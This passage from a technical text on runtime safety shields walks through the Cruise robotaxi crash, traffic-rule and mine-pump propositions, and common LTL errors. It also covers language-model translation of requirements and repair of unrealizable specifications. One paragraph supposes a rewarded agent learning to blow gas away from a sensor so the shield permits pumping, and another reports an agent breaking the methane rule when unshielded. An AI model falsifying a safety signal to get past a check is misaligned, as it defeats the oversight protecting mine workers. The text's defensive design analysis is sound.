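Cruise (2024) commissioned two reports on the accident and filed them with the California Public Utilities Commission. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with officials, and the engineering consultancy Exponent looked for the technical causes. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included General Motors as well as Cruise. Exponent relied on data from Cruise, and the public version of its report has many blacked-out passages. Still, its main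 finding about the dragging is unflattering to the company.

According to Exponent, the car's response to a collision depended partly on which side was hit. It would have made an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but it classified this one as a side collision, which led to a milder "outermost lane stop" meant to get the car out of active traffic.

The software located the impact using the object's track just before contact. At that moment, the car's body hid most of the woman from the lidar (laser sensors that measure distance). Only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, was in view, so the software placed her beside the car although she was in front of it.

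A mistake in the map made things worse. The car was already in the outermost lane and had no need to move, but the map mislabeled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the spot as a stopping place. If either label had been right, the car would probably have stayed where it was.

The software also kept losing its classification of the woman as a pedestrian around the moment of impact. This did not affect what the car did after the collision, because the designers had it treat anything other than a motor vehicle as a person. The car apparently had no equally cautious default for an impact whose position was uncertain.

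Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the accident. It also concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed some kind of impact and investigated before driving on.

In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) noted that the car's data showed it had probably hit a pedestrian and then lost track of her. He argued that it should have needed a remote operator's permission before moving. A specification could express this requirement with a proposition, `person_missing`, that becomes true when the car loses track of somebody close by and stays true until a human confirms where that person is.

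Koopman also warned about the term "minimal risk condition", the name of the state the car was trying to reach. The industry uses it to mean a stable stop intended to reduce the risk of a crash, but the risk need not be minimal. A reviewer who knows only the name could easily assume that it is.

A shield can go wrong in both of these ways. In Warsaw the software withheld an action the pilots had asked for, much as a pre-shield removes actions from the agent's list. In San Francisco the software carried out a manoeuvre its designers considered safer, as a post-shield does when it replaces the agent's choice. If a label is wrong, a pre-shield may remove the action that would have prevented harm, and a post-shield may substitute one that causes it.

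A learning agent adds a problem that neither accident had, because it may learn to make a label wrong. The pilots in Warsaw wanted to stop and had nothing to gain from making the landing gear sensors give a false reading. Suppose the mine's agent also controls a fan and earns points for pumping. The agent may well learn to blow the gas away from the sensor if that is easier than blowing it out of the mine. Its action would then make the label wrong, and the shield would let it pump.

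### What a traffic rule leaves open

The mine pump needs only a few propositions. Researchers who translate traffic law into logic must define many more, most of which are words that human drivers use without trouble. Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* that a car's behaviour consists of positions, speeds and accelerations, but the rules rely on vague concepts such as "maintaining safe distance".

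They dealt with this by first writing each rule with abstract propositions and then giving every proposition a concrete definition, a step they verified with a theorem prover (a program that checks mathematical proofs). This division is sensible because a lawyer can check the rule without following the physics. But a proof can't establish that a court would accept the concrete definition.

The text of the law often doesn't settle these definitions. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) calls traffic rules "fuzzy and not well defined" and proposes a method that includes a legal study as well as the formalization. For motorways, *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, 2020) had to combine the German traffic regulations with an international convention and court decisions. Intersections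 needed further work, and *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, 2022) covers those with traffic lights, with signs and with neither.

The definitions and figures in the next three examples are illustrations and do not come from these papers.

**Safe distance.** A natural definition is the gap that lets a car stop behind the car in front if that car brakes suddenly. If both travel at speed *v*, the follower reacts after time *t*, and the two cars brake at rates *b* (follower) and *c* (leader), with *b* no greater than *c*, the gap has to be at least

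*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*b* − *v*²/2*c*

At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the answer depends heavily on the figures somebody chooses:

| Reaction time | Leader's braking | Follower's braking | Required gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 9 m |
| 1 s | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 30 m |
| 1 s | 8 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 49 m |

A gap of 20 metres is safe in the first row and unsafe in the other two. A computer may react in 0.3 seconds, which supports the first row, but a wet road or worn tyres would support the last. The engineer also has to decide whether the car should estimate these values as it drives or always assume the worst case.

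If another driver cuts into the gap ahead, `safedistance` becomes false through no fault of the car behind. The rule `G safedistance` counts this as a violation, but a shield can't prevent it because it doesn't control the other car. The rule therefore needs an exception for cut-ins, and someone has to define when a cut-in begins. The start could be when the other car's indicator comes on, when its first wheel crosses the line, or when the whole car is in the lane.

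The exception also needs a time limit, say three seconds to restore the gap. *TR2MTL* (2024), which uses a language model to translate traffic rules into logic, describes LTL as unsuitable for durations like this and instead uses metric temporal logic, which attaches time limits to the operators. With a fixed time step, an engineer can still count steps in LTL, but three seconds at ten steps a second already makes a long formula. The language model can translate a time limit if the rule states one, but if the rule only requires a safe distance, there is no reaction time or braking rate to translate.

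**Justified braking.** A rule against braking hard without good reason has to define "hard", perhaps as more than 4 m/s², and "good reason". The easiest way to define a good reason is with a list, such as a red light, an obstacle or a braking car ahead. Such a list leaves unclear whether a plastic bag counts as an obstacle, or a deer at the roadside that might jump. It also leaves unclear whether the reason has to be real. If a sensor wrongly reports a child on the road, the car is right to brake on the information it has, even though a court would later see that nobody was there.

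An incomplete list is dangerous if a shield enforces the rule. If the list omits fallen trees, the shield could stop the agent from braking for one. It may therefore be better to use such a rule to review recorded drives, where a wrong verdict leads to an argument rather than a crash.

These definitions must also use quantities that the car can measure. Even a perfect legal definition of a cut-in is of little use if the cameras can't detect which side of the lane line a wheel is on. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of methods for automated driving, therefore treats perception together with planning.

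### A checklist for each proposition

For each proposition, the specification should record a definition, the sensor that supplies it, the threshold with its reason, and examples on both sides of the boundary. For `methane`, with the invented figures from above, the record could look like this:

| Entry | For `methane` |
|---|---|
| Definition | Gas at the pump's electrical switch could reach 5 per cent before the pump can stop |
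| Sensor source | A sensor beside the switch under the roof, holding its highest value between readings; if it stops responding, `methane` counts as true |
| Threshold and reason | 3 per cent: the 5 per cent explosive limit, minus 0.5 for sensor error and 1.5 for two minutes of rising gas |
| Examples where it is true | 3.1 per cent at the switch and clear air at floor level; a 12-second burst between two readings; a dead sensor |
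| Examples where it is false | 2.9 per cent at the switch and steady; 4 per cent in a distant tunnel with no air flow towards the pump |

A later engineer who knows the reason for the threshold can recalculate it. If the mine buys a sensor with half the error, the limit can rise to 3.25 per cent. The limit has to fall if ventilation gets worse and gas builds up faster.

The examples are probably the most useful entry for people who don't read formulas, and they should include awkward cases as well as obvious ones. Pilots can say whether an aircraft with its right wheels on the runway and its left wheels in the air should count as on the ground. A mine electrician who reads the last example in the table might object that air sometimes flows from that tunnel towards the pump, and the engineer can then change the definition before anyone computes a shield.

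## Writing the temporal formula

After engineers define `highwater`, `methane` and `pump`, they have to combine them into LTL formulas. LTL has few operators, and each rule for the mine pump fits on one line, but one missing letter can change which actions the shield allows, and the formula may still look right.

### A missing "always"

Suppose an engineer leaves the G out of guarantee 1:

```
intended:   G(highwater → X pump)
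written:    highwater → X pump
```

Without the G, the formula applies only to the first step of the trace. If the water is high at step 1, the pump has to be on at step 2, and after that the shield enforces nothing about high water. If the water is low at step 1, the formula already holds and the shield never makes the agent pump. The mine can then fill up while the violation count stays at zero, and an agent penalized for using electricity has an incentive not to pump.

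The synthesis program does not warn about the missing G, and this error can hide a missing assumption. With the correct formula, the program cannot produce a shield without assumption 2 (high water and methane never coincide). With the G missing, the two guarantees can conflict only if both signals are present at step 1. If the model rules out such a start, the program produces a shield with or without the assumption.

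Omitting parentheses can also change what a formula requires. Most tools parse `G highwater → X pump` as `(G highwater) → X pump`, which requires pumping at step 2 only if the water stays high forever. A single low reading, however late, satisfies the formula.

### One step too late

Guarantee 2, `G(methane → X ¬pump)`, takes effect one step later than its prose version requires. `G(methane → ¬pump)` would match the prose. Here are the settings that each formula allows if methane is present at steps 2 and 3 and the water is never high:

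| Step | Methane | Allowed with the X | Allowed without the X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | on or off | on or off |
| 2 | yes | on or off | off |
| 3 | yes | off | off |
| 4 | no | off | on or off |
| 5 | no | on or off | on or off |

The mismatch is much worse when the methane reading flickers. If methane is present at every even-numbered step, the formula with the X allows pumping at every step with methane and forbids it at every clear step after step 1.

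Deleting the X fixes the mismatch, but the new rule conflicts with guarantee 1 whenever methane appears one step after high water.

### An "until" that requires too much

An engineer might prefer to write that after methane appears, the pump stays off until the air is clear:

```
G(methane → (¬pump U ¬methane))
```

The operator U requires its right-hand side to come true at some point. The formula therefore requires the pump to be off whenever there is methane, `G(methane → ¬pump)`, and the methane always to clear eventually, `G F ¬methane`. A pump controller cannot ensure that gas clears, so if the model allows methane to persist forever, no shield can guarantee the formula.

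The weak until, W, drops the second requirement, so `¬pump W ¬methane` also holds if the methane never clears and the pump never runs. Replacing U with W makes the whole formula equivalent to `G(methane → ¬pump)`, so the engineer did not need an until operator.

The engineer finds out about this error because the synthesis program returns no shield. If the engineer leaves out a G, the program still returns a shield that runs, so the mistake may go unnoticed.

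### How often people write the wrong formula

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began studying how people misunderstand LTL after two of them attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker's short introduction to the logic contained a mistake, and neither the speaker nor an audience with some knowledge of LTL noticed it.

They collected answers in four rounds over two years. In round 1, 90 students on an applied logic course at a US university wrote questions for each other and answered them, which produced a list of likely misunderstandings to test. Round 2 was a written survey of 57 students on the next year's course. In round 3, 29 researchers each answered nine questions drawn at random from that survey. All had seen LTL before, and 22 worked at least partly in formal methods. In round 4, 11 students explained their reasoning aloud as they answered, which helped separate slips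 from real misunderstandings.

| Round | Participants | Wrong when translating English into LTL | Wrong when translating LTL into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57 students | 47% | 23% |
| 3 | 29 researchers | 28% | 15% |
| 4 | 11 students | 47% | 24% |

A shield depends on someone writing a formula, and in every group, people were about twice as likely to make a mistake when writing a formula as when explaining one.

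Two of the researchers developed a code book of eleven labels for wrong answers. On a final test they agreed almost perfectly, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.91. Three of the labels cover the errors in the pump formulas above.

A missing or surplus "always" (G) was the most common error in writing formulas, with 47 cases in round 2, 7 in round 3 and 10 in round 4. Every question had at least one answer without a necessary G. Leaving out a G that belongs in front of the whole rule makes the formula strictly weaker, so a shield computed from it is too permissive. A G can also be missing inside a rule, as when an alarm should shut the pump down permanently. The correct formula is `G(alarm → G ¬pump)`, but with `G(alarm → ¬pump)` the agent can restart the pump as soon as the alarm stops.

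Participants placed a condition at the wrong step less often, in 17 cases across the three rounds. Many who made this error assumed that the right-hand side of an implication applies to the next step. Someone who believes this would write `G(highwater → pump)` and expect it to mean guarantee 1.

Students rarely confused the two kinds of until when writing formulas, but they often did when reading them. Half of the students in round 2 and nine of the eleven in round 4 overlooked that U requires its right-hand side to happen. They would probably see nothing wrong with the until formula for methane.

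Even experts had trouble with "eventually". One question asked for a formula meaning that a red light is on in exactly one state. Four of the researchers' answers contained errors like this one:

```
F(red ∧ X G ¬red)
```

The formula requires the light to go on at some point and stay off afterwards, but it allows any amount of flashing before that. Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper.

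The survey questions were about coloured lights and a toy locomotive, and most participants had no tool for testing their formulas. An engineer with a simulator would probably catch some of the errors. But a tool can't reveal an error that the formula and the system share, and real specifications are longer than those in the survey. The researchers also saw signs of misunderstanding behind some correct answers, which the error rates don't count.

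Some of the errors came from notation. In round 2 the students used a language that spelled the operator X as `after`, and several wrote it between two conditions, as in ordinary English. The language silently inserted an "and" between adjacent terms, so it accepted these formulas but gave them a different meaning. The language was based on the modelling language Alloy, whose board agreed to make such formulas a syntax error after Greenman and colleagues reported the problem.

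### Formulas for episodes that end

LTL traces are infinite, but reinforcement learning often runs in episodes that end at a goal, a failure or a step limit. LTLf is a version of LTL for finite traces. It uses the same operators, but the last step needs special care.

In LTLf, the usual X, called strong next, requires that a next step exists. If an episode ends with high water, `G(highwater → X pump)` is false because there is no next step in which the pump could be on. A violation counter would record a failure even if the agent had pumped whenever it should. LTLf also has a weak next, which is automatically true at the last step. If weak next replaces X, the same episode satisfies the formula.

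Rewriting a formula can change its meaning when episodes are finite. `X ¬pump` and `¬X pump` are equivalent in standard LTL, which assumes infinite traces, but at the last step of an episode the first is false and the second is true because there is no next step.

Liveness rules change even more. In LTL, `G F ¬highwater` means that high water always clears eventually. On a finite trace, it holds exactly when the water is not high at the last step, so a mine could be flooded for nearly the whole episode and still satisfy the rule.

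*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people handle these differences. In two classes at a British university that had just studied LTLf, 21 and 25 per cent of the formulas students wrote were wrong. Among people who attended a research symposium on finite-trace logics, or who received the survey through attendees, 34 per cent were wrong. These experts had a tight schedule and no lecture beforehand, and each answered only some of the questions, so their higher error rate doesn't mean they knew less than the students.

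One formula in the survey becomes, with the pump in place of a light:

```
G(pump → X(¬pump ∧ X pump))
```

In LTL, the formula means that after each step of pumping, the pump stops for one step and then runs again. On a finite trace, each step of pumping still requires pumping two steps later, so a trace satisfies the formula only if the pump never runs. Seven answers missed this. A shield that enforced the formula over finite episodes would keep the pump off throughout.

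The study also included beginners on a US course in embedded systems, who got about two thirds of their formulas wrong. Some of them thought a chain of X operators covered every step along the way. To state that a light cannot stay on for three steps in a row, eleven answers had the form `G ¬X X X red`. Applied to the pump, this formula bans pumping at every step from the fourth onwards. The correct version is `G ¬(pump ∧ X pump ∧ X X pump)`.

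### Patterns and structured English

Engineers can avoid some of these errors by filling in a tested template. Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett (1999) collected the best-known set in *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*. Each pattern describes a kind of requirement, such as absence (something never happens), universality (something always holds) or response (one event leads to another). The engineer chooses a pattern and a scope, which sets when the requirement applies (throughout the run, before some event, after it or between two events), then looks up the matching formula in the catalogue.

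Take the requirement "the pump must be on one step after high water". It sounds like a response, and with the scope "globally" the catalogue gives

```
G(highwater → F pump)
```

The formula now has the G, but the pattern uses F where the requirement needs X. This makes it a liveness property, so a shield would have no action to block, however long the agent delayed pumping. The universality pattern gives the right formula, but the engineer has to supply `highwater → X pump` as the condition that always holds, and is no less likely than before to get the X wrong.

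A later catalogue suits this requirement better. *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues, 2019) has separate patterns for reactions at different speeds:

| Pattern | Formula | For the mine pump |
|---|---|---|
| Instantaneous reaction | `G(p → q)` | The pump is off in the same step as methane |
| Prompt reaction | `G(p → X q)` | The pump is on one step after high water |
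| Delayed reaction | `G(p → F q)` | The pump comes on at some point after high water |

Anyone choosing between these names has to think about timing, so the catalogue makes it harder to pick a speed by accident, though it can't show which speed the mine needs.

FRET, NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, takes the same idea further. Engineers write requirements in a restricted form of English called FRETish, with fixed fields, and the tool translates them. The pump requirement becomes:

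```
whenever highwater the pump_controller shall at the next timepoint satisfy pump
```

| Field | Entry | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | left blank | The rule applies throughout, as with G |
| Condition | `whenever highwater` | The rule applies at each step with high water |
| Component | `the pump_controller` | The part of the system responsible |
| Timing | `at the next timepoint` | The X |
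| Response | `satisfy pump` | What has to be true |

*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) describes how FRET turns the sentence into metric temporal logic formulas, in versions that refer to either past or future steps, and passes them to other programs for analysis.

A blank scope is a sensible default in FRET because it means "always", but a blank timing field is riskier because it means "eventually". The choice between `when` and `whenever` also matters. A `when` rule applies at the moment its condition becomes true, so `when highwater` requires the pump to be on one step after the water rises but then lets it stop while the water is still high. Greenman and colleagues found the same ambiguity in plain English. They meant "Blue will turn on" to include a light that was already on, but some participants reasonably wrote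 a formula for a change from off to on.

### Translation by language models

Templates require training, and most requirements documents consist of ordinary sentences. Language models can translate those directly, and researchers have tested how well.

Newcomb and Ochoa took 15 requirements from seven software documents and had six models translate each one five times, with two worked examples in the prompt. They judged all 450 formulas by hand. The share of correct formulas was 83 per cent for GPT 5.2, 81 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, 75 for Claude Opus 4.5, 73 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 69 for Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super 49B and 63 for GPT 5-mini. With only 15 requirements, one hard sentence can shift a model's score by almost 7 points, so the ranking of the top models is unreliable.

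In *NEUROSTAR*, Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5 in a system that compares several translations of the same sentence into temporal formulas. The system turns each formula into an automaton and computes traces that some formulas accept and others reject. A language model then judges whether the original sentence allows each trace, and the system uses these judgments to revise the formulas.

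For the mine pump's methane rule, one candidate might include the X operator and another might not. The system would then find a trace in which the pump runs during the step when methane appears, and the model would judge whether "the pump must be off when methane is present" permits it. Judging the trace is easier than writing the formula. But if every candidate contains the same error, no trace separates them and the system accepts the wrong formula. Saha and colleagues accepted this limitation because in their tests the candidates were much more likely to all be right than to all be wrong.

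Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025) collected 112 requirements from two spacecraft systems for *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*. GPT-4o, an older model, translated 43.8 per cent of them correctly when given no examples. Their method, Req2LTL, has the model break each sentence into a tree of conditions, which a fixed program then assembles into a formula. When they used this method with GPT-4o, 88.4 per cent of the translations were correct.

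Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *NeuroNL2LTL*, used more than 200,000 requirements from thirteen fields and got far lower scores. They trained a small model, Flan-T5-XL, by rewarding formulas that passed logical checks, and 27.8 per cent of its translations matched the reference formula. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given five examples, reached 15.4 per cent.

| Source | Requirements | Model | Measure | Result |
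|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues | Robot instructions, ambiguous ones removed | Gemini 3.5 Flash with Kimi K2.5 | Equivalent to the reference formula | 96.4% |
| Newcomb and Ochoa | 15 from software documents | GPT 5.2 | Correct by hand, single attempt | 83% |
| Ma and colleagues | 112 from spacecraft | GPT-4o with Req2LTL | Two experts agree that it matches | 88.4% |
| Ma and colleagues | 112 from spacecraft | GPT-4o alone | Two experts agree that it matches | 43.8% |
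| Quansah and Bonnah | Test set from thirteen fields | Flan-T5-XL, specially trained | Equivalent to the reference formula | 27.8% |
| Quansah and Bonnah | Test set from thirteen fields | GPT-4o without examples | Equivalent to the reference formula | 8.3% |

### Why the results differ so much

Newer models account for only part of the spread in scores. GPT-4o without examples got 43.8 per cent on one set of requirements and 8.3 per cent on another, so much of the difference must come from the requirements and the scoring.

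Length and nesting greatly affect how well requirements are translated. The spacecraft requirements averaged 43.7 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 15.3 in the academic test sets that Ma and colleagues also used. Conditions were nested at least two deep in 63 per cent of the spacecraft requirements, compared with 10 per cent of the academic ones. Req2LTL scored about 95 per cent on the academic sets. Ma and colleagues also left out requirements with explicit time limits, such as "within 5 seconds", because they considered them beyond LTL, so even their harder set lacked a kind of rule that safety engineers need.

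The reference answers can also be wrong. One instruction in a common test set is "First go to AP1, then proceed to AP2 and stay there", where AP1 and AP2 are places. Read strictly, this forbids visiting AP2 before AP1. The reference formula allows it, so a formula that follows the strict reading is marked wrong. Saha and colleagues removed such cases from two of the test sets. On one of them, the score for ordinary prompting with the same models rose from 76.5 to 97.4 per cent. In another test set, they found that 76 per cent of the test questions also appeared in the training data.

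Who chooses the propositions also matters. Saha and colleagues gave their models a list of permitted propositions and rejected any formula that used others, while Newcomb and Ochoa required the models they tested to invent their own.

The test on real law is probably the most relevant to safety rules. Saha and colleagues ran their system on 108 sections of Virginia's driving code, which average 273 words, compared with 9 for the robot instructions. No reference formulas existed, so for each of 106 usable formulas the researchers took one shortest trace that the formula forbids and judged whether it broke the law, which it did in 83.9 per cent of cases.

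That figure is weak evidence that the formulas omit nothing. The test may expose a formula that forbids something legal, but a formula that covers only half of a section's prohibitions can pass, because the trace comes from the half it covers. Saha and colleagues describe the test as a necessary condition for correctness. A shield's user needs a check of everything the formula allows, which would have taken the researchers far more work.

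### Errors that persist

Missing conditions were the most common error in Newcomb and Ochoa's test, with 32 cases. Under one requirement, only the person who started a call could talk, and everyone else could only listen. Many formulas covered the speaker or the listeners but not both, and only 27 per cent of the translations were correct.

The models did even worse on a permission with exceptions. The requirement allowed manual override except in two special conditions, and the six models together got it right 17 per cent of the time. They tended to write that if neither condition held, override was permitted. This leaves the exceptions themselves unregulated. For the mine, the equivalent mistake would be to translate "the pump may run except in methane" as

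```
G(¬methane → pump_permitted)
```

When methane is present, the left-hand side is false, so the formula holds whatever the value of `pump_permitted`. The formula therefore does not restrict the pump in the one situation the rule exists for. A correct version would need `G(methane → ¬pump_permitted)`.

Scope errors occur when an operator or condition covers too much or too little of the sentence. Quansah and Bonnah examined 100 wrong formulas that had passed their logical checks and found scope errors in 41 and confusion between temporal operators, such as the two kinds of until, in 28. Ambiguous English can cause scope errors. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A". If "while avoiding A" applies only to C, a robot can drive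 through A on its way to B, but if it applies to the whole sentence, the robot must avoid A on either route. Their program uses a grammar-based parser and keeps both formulas so that the user can compare the resulting routes and choose.

Phrases such as "unless" and "as soon as possible" are mistranslated for similar reasons. One spacecraft requirement was that a value stay in force unless the system switched mode. The experts wrote this with an until operator, but GPT-4o turned the exception into one more condition at the start and omitted the until. Even Req2LTL translated "as soon as possible" as F (eventually), which sets no deadline, where the experts wanted X (at the next step).

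The last common failure is an ungrounded proposition, one that doesn't correspond to anything the system defines or measures. Quansah and Bonnah found this to be the main failure of the general-purpose models in their comparison, which used names that did not match the supplied definitions or made up new ones. Newcomb and Ochoa counted 29 badly formed propositions. Some combined several conditions, and others were the opposite of an existing proposition. If a model introduces both `pump_on` and `pump_off`, the synthesis program has no information that they exclude each other, so a formula that restricts one may leave the other free. GPT-4o did better on the spacecraft requirements, finding 98.5 per cent of the necessary propositions, although it combined them wrongly more than half the time.

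Simple logical filters catch only a minority of these errors. Quansah and Bonnah rejected formulas that were malformed, contradictory or true in every case, but 71.6 per cent of the wrong translations passed these checks.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for runtime rules on agents driven by language models, and reports how well model-written rules performed. Each rule has a trigger, a set of conditions and a response, such as blocking the action. The rules are simpler than LTL, but they do much the same job as a shield. For agents that control a body, such as a household robot, rules written by OpenAI's o1 had a precision of 95.56 per cent, meaning that nearly all the cases they flagged were really dangerous. Their recall was 70.96 per cent, so they missed almost three in ten of the dangerous cases. An engineer who reviewed only the interventions would not have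 seen these misses.

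## Stating assumptions and repairing specifications that cannot be enforced

Even when every formula matches its requirement, a shield that enforces them all may not exist. The mine pump has a shield only because its specification includes assumptions about the water and the gas. If the synthesis program finds no shield, engineers have to change an assumption or a guarantee, but some changes that produce a shield leave the mine as dangerous as before.

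### Why a false assumption cancels the guarantee

A GR(1) specification is an implication:

assumptions → guarantees

A specification that says the assumptions imply the guarantees is true whenever an assumption is false. For liveness rules, *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (2026) defines a correct run as one that either meets some assumption only finitely often or meets every guarantee infinitely often. A run that meets some assumption only finitely often is therefore correct whatever the system does.

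Suppose high water and methane coincide once in the mine, at step 100. Assumption 2 is then false for the whole trace, so the implication is true even if the pump runs in methane for the next year.

Taken literally, the implication would also excuse a violation at step 50, before the assumption fails at step 100. Synthesis tools therefore use a stricter version. *Unrealizable Cores for Reactive Systems Specifications* (2021) explains that, roughly, the system must satisfy its safety guarantees for as long as the environment satisfies its safety assumptions. The guarantees are then required for the first 99 steps but not afterward, because an assumption that has failed once counts as broken for the rest of the run.

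In practice, shield software usually keeps applying its rules where it can. The fixed shield that Georgescu and colleagues tested failed in every test episode, but the agent still spent about 99 per cent of its time in states where the guarantees did not conflict. In the remaining states, the shield left the choice to the agent, and the agent broke the methane guarantee in every episode. The researchers took this as a sign that pumping earned more reward.

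### A specification that no shield can enforce

The original guarantee 2 turns the pump off one step late. An engineer who notices this might delete the X and leave the high-water rule alone:

```
guarantee 1:   G(highwater → X pump)
guarantee 2:   G(methane → ¬pump)
```

Each line is reasonable, but the specification is now unrealizable, which means that no controller can keep it in every environment that the assumptions allow. Two steps are enough to break it:

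| Step | High water | Methane | Guarantee 1 | Guarantee 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | no demand yet | no demand |
| 2 | no | yes | pump on | pump off |

The assumptions permit this sequence because high water and methane never coincide, and assumption 1 can only rule out high water, which is absent at step 2. A counterstrategy is a plan by which the environment forces a violation. This one is a fixed sequence, but in general the environment's moves can depend on what the controller has done so far.

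The new guarantee 2 also depends on the order of events within a step. In a GR(1) game, the environment moves first and the system responds, so the controller has the methane reading before it sets the pump. Software that sets the pump first and reads the sensor afterwards could run the pump only when methane could be ruled out in advance.

### Four changes that produce a shield

The engineer can resolve the conflict in several ways. All four changes in this table make the specification realizable:

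| Change | Pump at step 2 | Hazard that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Assume that methane never follows high water: `G(highwater → X ¬methane)` | undefined | explosion or flood whenever methane does follow |
| Excuse the pump when methane arrives: `G((highwater ∧ X ¬methane) → X pump)` | off | flood if the methane lasts |
| Put the X back into guarantee 2 | on | explosion in the first step of methane |
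| Respond to high water at once: `G(highwater → pump)` | off | both signals together, which assumption 2 rules out |

The extra assumption is the easiest change to make, but it is the hardest to defend because it removes the conflict from the game without changing how methane behaves in the mine. In the simulated mine, methane appears after a step of clear air with probability 1/6. If the water has no influence on that probability, the assumption fails about one time in six after a step of high water and clear air. An engineer could justify the assumption only with a fact about the mine, such as that a fan reliably clears the air near the pump whenever the water is high.

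*Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) notes that complete models of an environment are hard to build, so much of the literature specifies only the environment behaviour that synthesis needs. It warns that engineers may then write assumptions to obtain a controller, whether or not the assumptions describe the place where it will run. Assumption 2 is open to the same criticism, since methane can seep into a mine whatever the water level.

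Dropping the requirement to run the pump when there is methane is more honest, because no controller can have the pump on and off at once. But the water may keep rising while the pump is off. Methane lasts four steps on average in the simulated mine, which is long enough for the fastest inflow to raise the water from the high-water mark to the simulator's maximum. The mine would need some other protection against flooding, such as better ventilation or a pump that can run safely in gas.

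Putting the X back restores the original specification, which allows one step of pumping while methane is present. Anyone who reads only the synthesis program's output would see a failed specification become a working one.

All three changes make more traces count as correct, because each strengthens the left-hand side of an implication or relaxes its right-hand side. Putting the X back also forbids some traces that were previously allowed. An added assumption therefore deserves as much suspicion as a weakened guarantee, even though it looks like a harmless statement about the environment.

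Responding to high water in the same step best preserves the intent. The pump runs at step 1, stops at step 2 and never runs in methane. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel use this pair of same-step rules in their own version of the mine pump. The rules work if the motor can start and stop within one step. If the motor needs ten seconds to stop and a step lasts one second, `pump` can be false while the motor is still turning in methane. The engineer then has to lengthen the step or lower the methane limit.

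### Finding the conflict in a long specification

An engineer can spot the conflict by eye when there are only two guarantees, but with fifty it helps to have a program that computes an unrealizable core. This is a set of guarantees that no controller can satisfy together, but that becomes realizable if any one of them is removed. In the example above, the core consists of both guarantees. If the specification also had the low-water rule, the core would not include it, and the engineer would know to look for the conflict among the other guarantees.

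A specification can have several cores, and the simplest repair deletes at least one guarantee from each. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel tried this on their mine pump after high water and methane had occurred together. Deleting the high-water rule produced a controller that never pumped, and deleting the methane rule produced one that always pumped. The program they used to compute cores sometimes returned non-minimal sets.

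Conflicts between numerical rules are harder to see. Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, developed a method for shields whose inputs and outputs are numbers and can therefore take infinitely many values. In their example, the environment picks an integer *x* at each step and the system answers with an integer *y*:

```
G( (x < 2 → X(y > 1)) ∧ (x ≥ 2 → y < x) )
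```

The environment wins by picking 1 and then 2. *y* must then be greater than 1 at the next step because of the first pick and less than 2 at that same step because of the second, and no integer is both.

To find such a sequence, the program writes out the formula for *k* steps and searches for values of *x* that lead to a violation whatever the system answers. In this example, it finds no such values for *k* = 1 and finds the pair above for *k* = 2. Rodríguez and colleagues call this an unconditional explanation, because the environment needs no information about the system's moves. The two-step plan against the pump is also unconditional. When no fixed sequence works, the program can search for a conditional explanation, in which the environment's moves depend on the system's earlier answers.

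Every explanation the method finds describes a real conflict. If it finds no unconditional explanation, the specification may still be unrealizable, and failing to find a conditional explanation only rules out a forced violation within *k* steps. An explanation is much easier to read than a complete counterstrategy, which can be a large state machine. But it doesn't include a repair, so the engineer still has to decide which rule to relax.

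### Programs that propose assumptions

Other programs propose a repair, usually a new assumption. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, observed that specifications are often unrealizable because their assumptions are incomplete. Their algorithm computes an assumption that restricts only the environment, and as little as possible. It removes a minimal set of the environment's moves from the game, then places fairness conditions on some of the remaining moves.

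Later programs often start from a counterstrategy. *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) describes a program that generates assumptions that would rule out the counterstrategy, adds one of them and tests the specification again. It repeats this with a new counterstrategy each time until the specification is realizable or the search reaches a set depth. In *Interpolation-Based GR(1) Assumptions Refinement* (2016), Cavezza and Alrajeh targeted the new assumptions directly at the unrealizable core, which reduced the number of rounds and required no user input.

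Requiring no input is convenient, but it also means that nobody has checked the assumption against the mine. Each of these lines rules out the two-step plan against the pump and makes the specification realizable:

```
G(highwater → X ¬methane)
G ¬methane
G ¬highwater
```

The last two assumptions rule out a hazard entirely. A program designed to choose the weakest assumption would select the first, which excludes the fewest traces, but that assumption is also false in the simulated mine.

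The output is still useful if an engineer treats each proposed assumption as a question. A mining engineer can answer "Can methane appear one step after high water?" without reading formal logic. If the answer is yes, the engineer rejects the assumption and learns of a situation the guarantees must cover.

### Winning by breaking an assumption

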